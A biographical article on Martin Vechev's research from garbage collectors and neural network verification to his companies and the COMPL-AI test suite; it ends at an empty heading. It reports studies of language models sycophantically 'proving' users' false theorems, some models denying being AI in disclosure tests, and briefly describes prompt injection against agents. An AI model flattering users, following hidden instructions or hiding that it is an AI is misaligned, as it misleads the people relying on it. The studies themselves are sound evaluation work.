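# Martin Vechev: career from Cambridge and IBM Research to ETH Zurich and INSAIT

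## Education and early research on concurrent programs, 1991 to 2011

Martin Vechev (born 24 July 1977) is a Bulgarian computer scientist and a full professor at ETH Zurich, where he leads the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab). He also founded INSAIT, a research institute for computer science and artificial intelligence in his native Sofia. Much of his research is on how to prove what software can and cannot do, and it began with concurrent programs, which run several activities at the same time.

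Vechev attended the Sofia High School of Mathematics from 1991 to 1994, according to the President of Bulgaria's page *Martin Vechev (2009)*, a short biography written for an award he won that year. He then took a B.Sc. at Simon Fraser University in Canada in 2001. His ETH Zurich page dates his doctorate at the University of Cambridge from 2003 to 2008, while the President's page gives 2007 as the year of his defence. Cambridge's thesis list shows that he started on 1 October 2003, submitted on 5 April 2007 and received approval on 9 October 2007. The university may have formally conferred the degree in 2008. Martin Richards, a senior lecturer in the Computer Laboratory, supervised his thesis, "Derivation and evaluation of concurrent collectors".

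His original PhD topic was "Analysis of complete programs", according to the University of Cambridge's *List of PhD students by supervisor*. The phrase belongs to static program analysis, which works out what a program can do by examining its code without running it. A test covers one run, whereas a static analysis aims to cover every run. The difference matters most for concurrent programs, in which several threads (separate sequences of instructions) run at once and share data. Their steps interleave in an order that varies between runs and that the programmer does not control. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a fault may show up in only one of them.

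### The hidden object

The thesis deals with concurrent garbage collectors, which are notoriously hard to get right. In languages such as Java and C#, a component called the garbage collector frees memory so that the programmer doesn't have to. It starts from the pointers that the program can use directly, follows pointers from object to object, and marks everything it reaches. The program can't reach the objects left unmarked, so the collector frees them. The easy way to do this is to stop the program first, but with several gigabytes of objects the pauses become very long. A concurrent collector avoids these pauses by working while the program runs, but the program then keeps changing the pointers that the collector is following.

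If the collector has scanned object A but not object B, and B holds the only pointer to a third object, C, the program can copy that pointer into A and erase it from B. The collector then finds no pointer to C when it scans B, and it does not rescan A. C stays unmarked, so the collector frees it even though A still points to it, and the program will eventually read memory that now holds something else.

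The usual remedy is a write barrier, a few extra instructions that run whenever the program changes a pointer. Edsger Dijkstra's version records the new pointer, so C goes on the collector's list when the program copies its address into A. Taiichi Yuasa's version records the pointer that the program overwrites, so C goes on the list when the program erases its address from B. Either version is enough to keep the collector from freeing C.

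If the program had erased B's pointer without copying it anywhere, C would be garbage, yet Yuasa's barrier would still keep it until the next collection. Programmers call such objects floating garbage. Dijkstra's barrier lets the collector reclaim C without waiting for the next collection, but a collector of that type can have trouble finishing because the program keeps creating objects and attaching them to places the collector has already visited, and the collector has to go back and trace them. Collectors that record new pointers are called incremental-update collectors. Those that record overwritten pointers are called snapshot collectors because they keep everything reachable when the collection began.

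Even very good computer scientists made mistakes in these algorithms. Guy Steele had to correct his own early algorithm, other researchers found an error in Dijkstra's, and a later collector for the language ML also contained one. Some algorithms were correct but had faulty proofs. Because each design was different, a proof for one did not help prove the next one correct.

### One algorithm and its descendants

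Vechev, Bacon and colleagues (2005), in *Derivation and evaluation of concurrent collectors*, described a single abstract garbage collector and derived the existing snapshot and incremental-update collectors from it by making it less precise, so that it kept more garbage. They also derived a new hybrid. The group, which included researchers at IBM, built the collectors into J9, IBM's product for running Java programs, and compared them on five benchmarks. The incremental-update collectors needed less memory than the snapshot collectors on three benchmarks but took longer on four, because they had to repeat work at the end. The hybrid needed about as little memory as the incremental-update collectors, without the repeated work. Five benchmarks is a small sample, but the trade-off is what one would expect from the two designs' barriers.

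The theory was weaker than the measurements. A year later, Vechev and two IBM researchers, Eran Yahav (who later joined INSAIT's board) and David Bacon, wrote that the earlier paper had really contained two very complex abstract algorithms, had described the steps between collectors only informally, and had offered no way to relate the results to one another. They tried to fix these problems in *Correctness-Preserving Derivation of Concurrent Garbage Collection Algorithms* (2006).

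In their framework, the program and the collector write to a shared log. An entry for a changed pointer lists the object, the field, the old value and the new value, so the log holds both what Dijkstra's barrier records and what Yuasa's records. From time to time the collector calls a function named *expose*, which reads the log and returns objects that the program may have hidden. The collector marks those objects and continues tracing from them. With one exception, concerning newly created objects, the collectors in the family differ only in their *expose* function.

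The starting point, which they named Apex, is the most precise. Its *expose* finds every field that the program changed after the collector had passed it, and returns what each field holds now. In the example above, it finds the field in A and returns C. However, Apex has to rescan all such fields in one indivisible step while the program waits.

Everything else follows from a simple observation. A collector is safe if it marks at least every object still in use. So if one *expose* function returns all the hidden objects, any function that returns those and some more is safe too, and the extras only waste memory for a while. This gives both a recipe for new collectors and a way of ranking them. Collector 1 is more precise than collector 2 if, for every log *l* that collector 2 can produce by the time it has nothing left to trace,

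expose₁(*l*) ⊆ expose₂(*l*).

Comparing the two functions on the same log removes the effect of timing. Running both collectors and counting the objects each one marks does not work, because the timing of a particular run can make a collector that always exposes more objects mark fewer.

The 2006 paper has five kinds of transformation, each of which can apply to some objects and not to others:

- The collector can track its progress object by object instead of field by field, which is cheaper and less exact.
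- It can replace rescanning with a count, taken from the log, of the pointers to an object from places already scanned.
- It can cap that count. To the authors' knowledge every existing collector used the crudest possible cap, a single bit that stays set once a pointer has appeared. They expected two or three bits to recover most of the lost precision.
- It can protect an object by recording overwritten pointers instead of new ones.
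- It can treat newly created objects more cautiously, in the extreme case by assuming that all of them are in use.

Comparing only the exposed objects does not work for the switch from recording new pointers to recording overwritten ones. In the paper's worked example, Apex exposes only object E. If the collector tracks its progress through one object less finely, and counts pointers instead of rescanning, it exposes E and B. A collector that records overwritten pointers exposes B, C and D, but not E. It is still safe because it reaches E by tracing from those objects. For this transformation, Vechev, Yahav and Bacon therefore compared everything reachable from the exposed objects. They also required that an object switch only if a chain of objects that have already switched leads to it from one of the program's starting pointers.

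This scheme produces collectors in the style of Steele, Dijkstra and Yuasa, in decreasing order of precision, along with several new ones. Some of the new collectors use "yellow objects", which start unmarked and so can still be freed during the current collection. The collector need not trace through them because the log already accounts for every pointer the program stores in them. This lets the collector finish without treating all new objects as permanent.

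The proofs cover only the transformations, so they do not fully establish that the garbage collectors are correct. Vechev and his co-authors assumed that Apex itself was correct, which they said they had not yet proved. They also assumed that a write barrier always runs as one indivisible step, which is true of some real systems but not others, and they left out the details of how the collector frees memory. Their work reduced many separate proofs to one outstanding proof about a fairly simple algorithm.

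### Inferring synchronization at IBM

In 2007 Vechev joined the IBM T.J. Watson Research Center in New York as a research staff member and stayed until 2011. He continued his work on collectors there, automating more of it. *CGCExplorer*, by Vechev, Yahav and colleagues, presents a framework in which a designer supplies building blocks for a collector. The software then assembles candidates from them and checks each one by model checking, a systematic search through the states a program can reach.

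Vechev, Yahav and Yorsh (2010) then did something similar for concurrent programs in general. Programmers use synchronization to keep threads from interfering with one another, for instance by declaring a stretch of code atomic, so that no other thread can act in the middle of it. Too little synchronization causes faults that may appear only once in a thousand runs, while too much keeps threads waiting and removes most of the benefit of using several. Their paper, *Abstraction-Guided Synthesis of Synchronization*, presented a method that infers where the atomic sections should go.

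A small example, which Elgethun (2019), in *Abstraction Guided Synthesis of Synchronization*, goes through in slides for a University of Oslo course, shows the idea. Three threads share variables that all start at 0. One thread adds 1 to z, twice. Another adds z to x, twice. The third sets y1 to f(x), then sets y2 to x, and then checks that y1 and y2 differ. Here f(1) is 3, and for every other input f gives at least 5. Leaving the final check aside, the six steps can interleave in 90 ways, and nearly all of them are harmless. This one is not:

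1. z becomes 1.
2. x becomes 1.
3. y1 becomes f(1), which is 3.
4. z becomes 2.
5. x becomes 3.
6. y2 becomes 3, and the check fails.

(Swapping steps 3 and 4 gives the same failure, since neither affects the other.) In this order, every thread is interrupted between its two steps. Making any one of the three pairs atomic would rule out the failure, so the tool records the condition that at least one of them must be atomic. It adds a condition for each other failing order it finds, then looks for atomic sections that satisfy all the conditions while restricting the threads as little as possible. In the example, one atomic pair is enough and still allows 30 of the 90 orders, whereas making all three pairs atomic would allow only 6.

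Listing every order is impractical for a program of realistic size, and many programs have infinitely many possible states. The method therefore uses abstract interpretation, which computes with sets of possible values so that one calculation covers every case in a set. For example, the tool might record only that y1 is between 3 and 6 and y2 is between 0 and 4. This can cause false alarms. Because the two ranges overlap, the tool cannot rule out that y1 equals y2, even for orders in which they are never equal.

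Conventional verification handles a false alarm by refining the abstraction, which means keeping more detail and doing more computation, and then trying again. Vechev, Yahav and Yorsh added the option of changing the program. If the tool cannot prove that some order of steps is safe, it may insert an atomic section that makes the order impossible. The resulting program satisfies its specification, but the tool may have forbidden safe orders because the abstraction was too coarse to prove them safe. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much speed the program loses and whether someone has written a specification. Vechev and his colleagues built a prototype that used numerical abstractions and verified several programs with it.

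Modern processors may reorder a program's reads and writes to memory to save time, and a memory fence is an instruction that prevents this at a given point. A talk abstract from the Technion in Israel describes joint work with Vechev, Michael Kuperstein and Greta Yorsh that applies the same idea to infer fences as well as atomic sections.

### Awards from IBM and from Bulgaria

Vechev's page at ETH Zurich lists several internal IBM awards, including a Research Division Award, an Outstanding Project Award, Invention and Outstanding Technical Achievement Awards, and an Extraordinary Accomplishment Award from John Kelly, the director of IBM Research. The page does not link any of them to a particular project. He received at least one before the end of 2009, since the President's biography already mentions an IBM award for technical achievement.

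Vechev received the John Atanasoff Award from the President of Bulgaria in 2009. The award dates from 2003 and is named after the computer pioneer of Bulgarian descent. It goes each year to a Bulgarian scientist under 35, according to Petrov (2010) in *Kuzman Ganchev Receives Presidential Award from the Republic of Bulgaria*. The President of Bulgaria's page describes Vechev's work as the automatic inference of efficient synchronization, and credits him with 20 international publications and with founding the first conference on practical methods for synthesizing concurrent programs. It also states that the next generation of US military ships has used results of his work, but it does not identify the ships or the software, and Vechev's own page does not repeat the claim. He later received an award from his own field, the 2019 Robin Milner Young Researcher Award, whose citation also covers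 this early work.

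## The ETH Zurich lab: learning from code and proofs about neural networks

Vechev left IBM in 2011, and by 2012 he was taking on doctoral students at ETH Zurich for a new group, the Software Reliability Lab. The group later became the SRI Lab, though its news list still uses the old abbreviation, SRL, in entries from around the start of 2016. Vechev's promotions are harder to date. An undated profile, The Org's *Martin Vechev*, lists him as an associate professor after the 2020 sale of his first two companies. He is now a full professor.

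At first the lab carried on with concurrency. It won a three-year Swiss grant for "Practical Synthesis", and in 2013 it received an award at the OOPSLA programming conference for software that finds races, cases where the result depends on which of two events comes first, in event-driven programs. Vechev's work with Veselin Raychev, one of the lab's first doctoral students, took the group into machine learning.

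### Guessing names from other people's code

The kind of analysis that Vechev had worked on until then can establish that a variable always holds a number, but not that it ought to be named *step*. Programmers choose names by convention, and those conventions can be found in other people's code. By the early 2010s, sites such as GitHub held enormous amounts of code, which researchers had started to call "Big Code". A talk by Bielik, Raychev and Vechev (2015), *Programming with "Big Code"*, lists the lab's early papers on the subject, beginning with one from 2014 on completing unfinished code.

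The best-known result was JSNice, a tool for JavaScript that Raychev, Vechev and Krause built and described in *Predicting Program Properties from "Big Code"* (2015). Websites often send JavaScript to the browser in minified form, with local names cut to a letter or so, which saves bandwidth but makes the code hard to read. JSNice tries to restore sensible names, and it also predicts variables' types, such as number, string or array.

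One of the paper's examples is a function that cuts a string into pieces of a given length. After minification its variables are `e`, `t`, `n`, `r` and `i`, and it contains these three expressions:

- `i += t`
- `i < r`
- `r = e.length`

JSNice turns each of them into a link between two names. In the last one, `length` is a built-in property of strings, so its name is fixed, and it serves as an anchor for the others. Training on existing programs has given every pair of names a score for every kind of link:

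| Link | Candidate names | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `i += t` | i, step | 0.5 |
| `i < r` | i, len | 0.8 |
| `i < r` | i, length | 0.6 |
| `r = e.length` | length, length | 0.5 |
| `r = e.length` | len, length | 0.4 |

If JSNice considered only the last expression, it would rename `r` to *length*. But `r` also appears in `i < r`, where *len* scores higher. The totals are 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.7 for *len* and 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.6 for *length*, so JSNice picks *len*. It also renames `e` to *str* and `t` to *step*, and leaves `i` unchanged. For `n`, the array that collects the pieces, it picks *colNames*, which is a poor guess because the function has nothing to do with columns.

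The model behind this is a conditional random field, a type of probabilistic graphical model. For a program *x* and a complete set of predictions *y*, it defines

Pr(*y* | *x*) = exp(score(*y*, *x*)) / Z(*x*), where score(*y*, *x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(*y*, *x*).

Each feature *f*ᵢ detects a pattern, such as *i* and *step* on the two sides of `+=`, and training sets its weight *w*ᵢ so that the names real programmers chose score higher than the alternatives. Z(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every *y*, so JSNice can find the best names without computing it. JSNice uses separate models for names and types, and each model predicts all its unknowns together.

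There are too many combinations to try them all, so JSNice searches approximately and considers only a limited number of high-scoring candidates at each step. This takes about a tenth of a second per program. A simpler search without that limit took almost two minutes and was slightly less accurate.

Raychev and colleagues trained the models on 324,501 files from GitHub, then tested JSNice on 2,710 files from a different site, which they had minified. JSNice recovered the exact original name in 63.4% of cases. Leaving the minified code untouched would score 25.3%, because minifiers keep some names, so the model adds about 38 percentage points. Training on a tenth of the data lowered accuracy to 54.5%, and predicting each name without regard to the other unknown names lowered it by about as much, to 54.1%. Exact matching is a strict test, since *len* counts as wrong if the programmer wrote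 *length*.

JSNice predicted types for 66.9% of function parameters, and 81.6% of those predictions matched what the programmer had written. The programmers' own types were sometimes wrong. Of 396 test programs with handwritten types, only 107 passed Google's type checker. With JSNice's types, 227 passed, because the tool fixed 141 programs and broke 21.

More than 30,000 developers used JSNice in the week after its release. Vechev received a Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC) for this line of work, which SRI Lab's *About me* page calls "AI for Programming". This work also led to the company DeepCode.

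### Proofs about neural networks

JSNice is useful even though it gets more than a third of names wrong, because a bad variable name does little harm. Mistakes by a neural network in a car or an aircraft can be far more harmful. Around 2018, after several years of applying machine learning to program analysis, Vechev's lab began applying program analysis to machine learning.

The lab took up the problem of adversarial examples. A network may classify an image correctly, then give a different answer after changes too small for a person to notice. Testing can find such changes but can't rule them out. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten 8 in which 84 bright pixels may each become brighter. At ordinary computer precision, this allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images.

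Certified robustness is a proof that a network gives the same label to an input under every permitted change. In the most common version, the proof covers every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a limit ε. AI2 finds such proofs by abstract interpretation, the method that Vechev, Yahav and Yorsh had used for concurrent programs. It encloses all the permitted images in a geometric shape, computes how each layer of the network transforms that shape, and checks that every point in the final shape has the same label. The final shape may contain points that no permitted image produces, but it always contains every point that one does, so a successful proof holds for all permitted images. If the check fails, the network may still be robust, because the extra points may have caused the failure.

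How loose it is depends on what the analysis remembers. Many networks use a function named ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Take an input *x* between 0 and 1 and a tiny network:

*a* = ReLU(*x*), *b* = ReLU(*x*), *y* = *a* − *b* + 0.5.

The goal is to prove that *y* is positive. Interval analysis stores only a range for each number. Both *a* and *b* lie in [0, 1], so it puts *a* − *b* in [−1, 1] and *y* in [−0.5, 1.5]. The proof fails because the intervals allow *a* to be 0 while *b* is 1, which can never happen. An analysis that also records how *a* and *b* depend on *x* can prove that *y* is positive. Since *x* is never negative, ReLU returns it unchanged, so *a* and *b* both equal *x*, which makes *y* exactly 0.5.

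AI2 can track such dependencies with zonotopes, shapes that describe several numbers in terms of shared unknowns. A year later, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepPoly. It instead gives each number in the network one upper and one lower bound, both written in terms of earlier numbers, plus an ordinary interval. Allowing only one bound on each side keeps the calculation from growing too large.

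DeepPoly still loses precision at every neuron whose input could be either positive or negative, and larger values of ε produce more such neurons. If *x* in the example can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, ReLU bends in the middle of the range, and DeepPoly has to enclose the bend between straight lines. It then bounds *a* between 0 and (*x* + 1)/2, and does the same for *b*. These bounds show only that *y* lies in [−0.5, 1.5], the same range the intervals gave, although *y* is still always 0.5.

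Gehr and colleagues proved robustness properties for convolutional networks (the standard design for images at the time) with 53,000 neurons, and for simpler, fully connected networks with 1,800. On networks with at least 1,200 neurons, AI2 took a few minutes, while Reluplex, an earlier tool based on logical constraints, took hours. The team used only ten images from each of two collections, so the experiment showed that such proofs were possible but was weaker evidence of how often they would succeed.

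Singh and colleagues tested networks with up to 88,500 neurons on 100 images per collection, leaving out those that the network misclassified. On a medium-sized network for handwritten digits, DeepPoly proved 69% of the properties at ε = 0.01 (with pixel values running from 0 to 1), compared with 46% for DeepZ, a zonotope system from the same lab. DeepPoly also proved that a network gave the right answer for one image of a 3 rotated by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees, even if each pixel had first changed by up to 0.001. One calculation for the whole range of angles was too imprecise, so they split the range into 220 parts and proved each part separately, which took about eight minutes.

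These networks were small even by the standards of 2019. The computation required by the most precise verifiers still grows exponentially with network size, so researchers have also tried to make networks easier to verify. One method, certified training, computes bounds for the worst permitted change during training and adjusts the network to improve them. Vechev's lab was among the first to propose it, in 2018.

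*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, compared the main methods under equal conditions. The table gives the network with the highest share of certified images in each setting. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet contain small color photographs, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with certified training | Correct and proved robust |
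|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.5% | 98.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.3% | 78.8% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.3% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 48.0% | 36.0% | 27.7% |

Certifying a network sacrifices almost no accuracy on digits but a lot on photographs. With a limit of 8/255, a change that is faint to the eye, the certified network misclassifies nearly half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained against simulated attacks, without any proof, keep much more of their accuracy. At 2/255, one of them classified 88.7% of unaltered images correctly and withstood the attacks on 72.4%, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images for that network within 1,000 seconds each. For most uses of image recognition, I doubt that many people would give up this much accuracy for a guarantee.

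The best training methods rely on plain intervals, even though that technique failed in the small example above. Tighter bounds tend to make training worse, apparently because they change too abruptly as the network's weights change. Mao and colleagues also found that much of the reported progress came from poorly tuned comparisons. On MNIST at 0.3, one of the newest methods was 0.52 percentage points ahead of basic interval training in the published results, but 0.10 points ahead after Mao and colleagues tuned both properly.

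A successful proof covers only one image and one kind of change. Each new image requires another run of the verifier, and a proof about small changes in brightness doesn't cover rotation, which can alter many pixels by a large amount. A proof of robustness also doesn't show that the label is correct. A network could provably label a bird as an airplane under every permitted change, so the last column of the table counts only images that the network labels correctly.

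### Awards, Silq and the lab's students

In 2019, Vechev received the Robin Milner Young Researcher Award from SIGPLAN, the programming languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery. The award comes with $2,500 and is open to researchers within 20 years of starting their careers. The citation on ACM SIGPLAN's *Robin Milner Young Researcher Award* page describes him as a pioneer who tends to enter new areas before most of his colleagues in programming languages. It gives more prominence to JSNice and the use of abstract interpretation to prove safety properties of neural networks than to his earlier work on concurrent programs. Yahav, his co-author from IBM, won the same award in 2020. Vechev has also received an ERC Consolidator Grant, which is for mid-career researchers, and SIGPLAN chose the JSNice paper as a research highlight.

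The lab also created Silq, a programming language for quantum computers. A quantum program can't simply discard its temporary values, because they may disturb the rest of the computation, so it has to reverse the steps that produced them. In most quantum languages programmers write these reversals themselves, but Silq adds them automatically. According to ACM SIGPLAN's *John C. Reynolds Doctoral Dissertation Award* page, Benjamin Bichsel's thesis, which covers Silq, won the award in 2024. Gagandeep Singh, whom Vechev supervised with Markus Püschel, won it in 2021 for a thesis that included DeepPoly. Raychev received an honorable mention for the ACM's own dissertation award.

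### Testing language models on false theorems

Language models are vastly larger than the networks in these experiments, and Vechev's group has turned to testing them. One area it tests is mathematics, where a model may produce a convincing proof of a false statement. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured how often this happens when the user supplies the false statement in *BrokenMath*, a joint project of ETH and INSAIT. They call this behavior sycophancy, the tendency to accept what a user says without question.

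They started with more than 600 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2025, recent enough that most models would not have seen the solutions in training. The language model GPT-5-mini used each solution to rewrite the problem as a plausible but false theorem. In one original problem, for instance, the task is to find all functions of a certain kind that satisfy *f*(*xy* + *c*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). In the altered version, the task is to prove that a nonzero one exists, although none does. A former medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and polished the results and threw out the weak ones, leaving 504 problems.

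GPT-5-mini also graded the answers, by majority vote over three attempts, and agreed with human graders on 95% of a sample of 250. An answer counted as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and "proved" the false statement. Among ten models, GPT-5 did this least often, in 29.0% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.1 most often, in 70.2%. Models that solved more of the original problems tended to be less sycophantic (correlation −0.62), although DeepSeek-V3.1 was among the better solvers.

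Some of these failures probably have little to do with deference, since a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to see that the altered version is false. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false statements when it had failed to solve the original problem, and 21.5% when it had solved it. The lower figure is better evidence of sycophancy, because the model had shown it could handle the mathematics.

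Petrov and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem. Telling the models to check the statement before proving it helped, most of all with DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate fell by 34 percentage points. But the models often proved the correct theorem without telling the user about the mistake. Additional training on good answers lowered the rate of a small model, Qwen3-4B, only from 55.6% to 51.0%. When the researchers made a false theorem look like the model's own, rates rose by up to 15.6 points, a concern for anyone who wants to use such systems to propose theorems as well as prove them. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

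## Companies founded from the research, and COMPL-AI

Vechev has co-founded six companies, several of them with his former doctoral students. They are DeepCode, ChainSecurity, LatticeFlow and the newer NetFabric, Invariant Labs and LogicStar. His ETH Zurich page lists only the first three.

### DeepCode

DeepCode came out of the lab's Big Code research. Vechev and Raychev had a prototype in 2013, according to Global University Venturing, and founded the company with Boris Paskalev in 2016. Its software read code as a programmer wrote it and pointed out errors and security flaws.

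Tools that do this are much older than DeepCode, but most of them relied on rules that experts wrote by hand. For example, if a website puts whatever a visitor types into a database query, an attacker can type a piece of the query language instead of a name, and so read or delete other people's data. To catch this, a conventional checker needs lists of the functions that return text from outside, those that make such text harmless, and those that send it to the database. It then follows the text through the program and warns if the text can reach the database without passing through a function that cleans it. The lists are hard to keep complete because every new library brings more functions to add. The checker misses attacks if a function that returns outside text isn't listed, and raises false alarms if one that cleans text is missing.

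A system that learns from existing programs can fill in much of this by itself. If thousands of projects call a function named *escape* on a visitor's text before putting it in a query, then *escape* probably makes text safe, and a project that skips it probably has a flaw. DeepCode could learn from billions of lines of code, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Cybersecurity Unicorn Snyk, which Is Valued at $2.6 Billion, Acquires DeepCode*. But such a system can mistake a common error for correct practice, because programmers copy one another's mistakes, and it has few examples to learn from when a library is rarely used.

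Electronic Specifier's *DeepCode is acquired by the unicorn in cybersecurity* reprinted part of ETH Zurich's announcement of the sale, which stressed that people could still understand how the system worked. This matters more for DeepCode than it did for JSNice, because anyone can see at a glance that *colNames* is a bad variable name, but a programmer has to understand a security warning before deciding whether to rewrite working code.

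The buyer was Snyk, a security company with more than 1.5 million developers on its platform. It announced the agreement in *Accelerating our developer-first vision with DeepCode* on 23 September 2020. The companies did not disclose the price. Two weeks earlier, Snyk had announced a $200 million investment that valued it at $2.6 billion. According to VISCHER (2021), a law firm that advised Snyk on the deal, it closed on 5 November, but Snyk later referred to an October acquisition.

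DeepCode's technology went into Snyk Code, a static analysis product for finding security flaws, which Snyk introduced within months of the purchase. Snyk promoted it as easier to use than older tools of this type, which it said developers found notoriously difficult, and designed it to fit into their ordinary work. Raychev also joined Snyk, where he was Director of AI, according to his INSAIT profile, *Dr. Veselin Raychev*. He left to join INSAIT in December 2023.

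### ChainSecurity, NetFabric, Invariant Labs and LogicStar

Vechev co-founded ChainSecurity in 2017, according to INSAIT's *Prof. Martin Vechev*. The company checked smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. A faulty contract can pay out to a thief, and the owner often cannot reverse the payment, so proving a contract correct matters more than it does for most software. SRI Lab released Securify, its own system for verifying smart contracts, around the same time. The lab credits ChainSecurity with preventing a serious security problem in a planned upgrade of the Ethereum blockchain. PwC Switzerland bought the company in 2020.

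NetFabric uses AI to monitor computer networks, a subject the lab had published on for years. Benjamin Bichsel, who wrote the prize-winning thesis on Silq, co-founded the company and became its chief executive. It had raised $2.2 million by 2024.

Invariant Labs worked on security for AI agents, systems that can act on a user's behalf, such as by sending email or running code. An agent that reads a web page may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden there as if they came from the user. Snyk bought Invariant Labs in 2025, its second purchase of a company that Vechev had co-founded. LogicStar, the last of the six, develops agents that are supposed to fix software bugs on their own, not just locate them for programmers as DeepCode did.

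### LatticeFlow

Vechev founded LatticeFlow in 2020 with two researchers from his lab, Petar Tsankov and Pavol Bielik, and with Andreas Krause, his co-author on JSNice. Tsankov became chief executive and Bielik chief technology officer, according to LatticeFlow.

LatticeFlow grew out of the same concern as the lab's work on certified robustness. A verifier such as DeepPoly deals with one image at a time, but a company that wants to use a model usually needs to know which kinds of images it gets wrong. Average accuracy can hide this. If a model classifies 96% of 9,800 daytime images correctly but only half of 200 images taken at night, its overall accuracy is still about 95%. LatticeFlow called such weaknesses blind spots. Its software automatically searched for them in computer vision models and also looked for errors in the data. Such a search can cover far larger models than a proof can,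 but it doesn't provide a proof's guarantee.

LatticeFlow raised $2.8 million in January 2021 from Global Founders Capital and btov Partners, which had also backed DeepCode. In October 2022 it raised another $12 million in a round led by Atlantic Bridge and OpenOcean, bringing the total to $14.8 million, according to FF News' *LatticeFlow Secures $12 Million to Eliminate AI Data and Model Blind Spots*. The article names Siemens Mobility, Intenseye, Voxel AI and Carscan as customers. Tech.eu's funding database lists no later round.

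Since then the company, now LatticeFlow AI, has moved from finding faults in vision models towards AI governance, helping organizations keep track of the AI they use and check it against rules. On 21 January 2026, LatticeFlow AI (2026) announced that it had bought AI Sonar, a Dublin company whose software detects "shadow AI", the AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. That September, LatticeFlow AI released a benchmark for political bias and announced in *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026) that such bias had grown. A company that sells AI evaluations has a commercial interest in such findings, which is a reason to look closely at the method, though not to dismiss the result. COMPL-AI, which LatticeFlow developed with Vechev's two research institutions, was an important step in the company's move towards governance.

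### COMPL-AI: from an article of law to a score

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets out broad duties, such as "appropriate traceability and explainability", without explaining how to measure them or how much is appropriate. On 16 October 2024, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow released COMPL-AI, an open-source test suite that turns requirements of the Act into measurements of language models. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Vechev is the last of the paper's twelve authors, who also include Tsankov and Bielik.

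The team started from six ethical principles in the Act. They decided that one principle, human agency and oversight, places no technical requirement on a model by itself. They derived technical requirements from the other five, then looked for existing benchmarks to measure each one or wrote their own. Every benchmark gives a score between 0 and 1.

Article 50(1), for example, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Guldimann and colleagues turned this into a technical requirement, "Disclosure of AI Presence", under the principle of transparency. To measure it, they generated 74 scenarios with yes/no questions about whether the model is human, some straightforward and others designed to mislead the model. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model denies being human.

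These are the results for six of the twelve models, with the broader scores to which they contribute:

| Model | Disclosure of AI presence | Transparency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Yi-34B | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

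COMPL-AI combines scores by simple averaging, since the Act does not rank its requirements. Yi-34B's transparency score is 0.46, the average of 0.62 for capabilities, 0.85 for interpretability, 0.36 for disclosure and 0 for traceability. Averaging that with the scores for the other four principles gives 0.75 overall. If Yi-34B had denied being human every time, its overall score would have risen only to 0.78. The model failed nearly two-thirds of the disclosure scenarios and still finished ahead of Mistral-7B, which failed almost none. An average may be good enough for a developer who wants a rough picture of a model, but it is a poor guide to legality, because a company that breaks one article of a law can't make up for it by doing well on the others.

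The disclosure test is also narrower than Article 50(1), because the legal duty applies to the whole product and COMPL-AI tests only the model. A clear notice on the screen might satisfy the duty regardless of how the model's responses describe it. A model with a perfect score might still be used in a product where users learn they are dealing with an AI only if they ask.

### The first results

INSAIT (2024) announced the suite with 27 benchmarks. Guldimann and colleagues ran at most 23 on the twelve models, though *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation*, an outside review from the same year, puts the number at roughly 27. Some tests needed training data that the team couldn't see, and others needed access that the closed models did not offer. For a few benchmarks, the team copied the developers' published scores.

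No model did well on everything. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. All twelve models scored at least 0.96 on avoiding harmful and toxic content, but their scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.80 on resistance to cyberattacks and from 0.37 to 0.63 on fairness. Larger and newer models were generally more capable but not better at everything else. Qwen1.5-72B, for example, had the fifth-highest score for capabilities and the lowest for fairness.

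Some scores reflect the limits of the tests more than the quality of the models. Every model got 0 for traceability, because none came with a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets software recognize machine-written text. To test protection of personal data, Guldimann and colleagues gave each model a person's name from a public dataset and checked whether it could complete that person's email address. Every model got a perfect score, but the researchers did not find this reassuring, because without the models' real training data they couldn't tell which addresses each model had seen. Their interpretability tests measured whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right, which is useful but only a small part of understanding its output. They found no adequate benchmark for explainability or corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results).

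These models are now old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. The developers of COMPL-AI have since released a second version with updated benchmarks, because newer models were scoring close to the maximum on some of the old ones and might have been trained on the questions. They also added a classification by risk and rebuilt the suite on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Some tests now grade a model's written answer, whereas the first version used the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice options. The developers therefore warn against comparing scores between versions, even on a benchmark with the same name.

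### Scores and legal compliance

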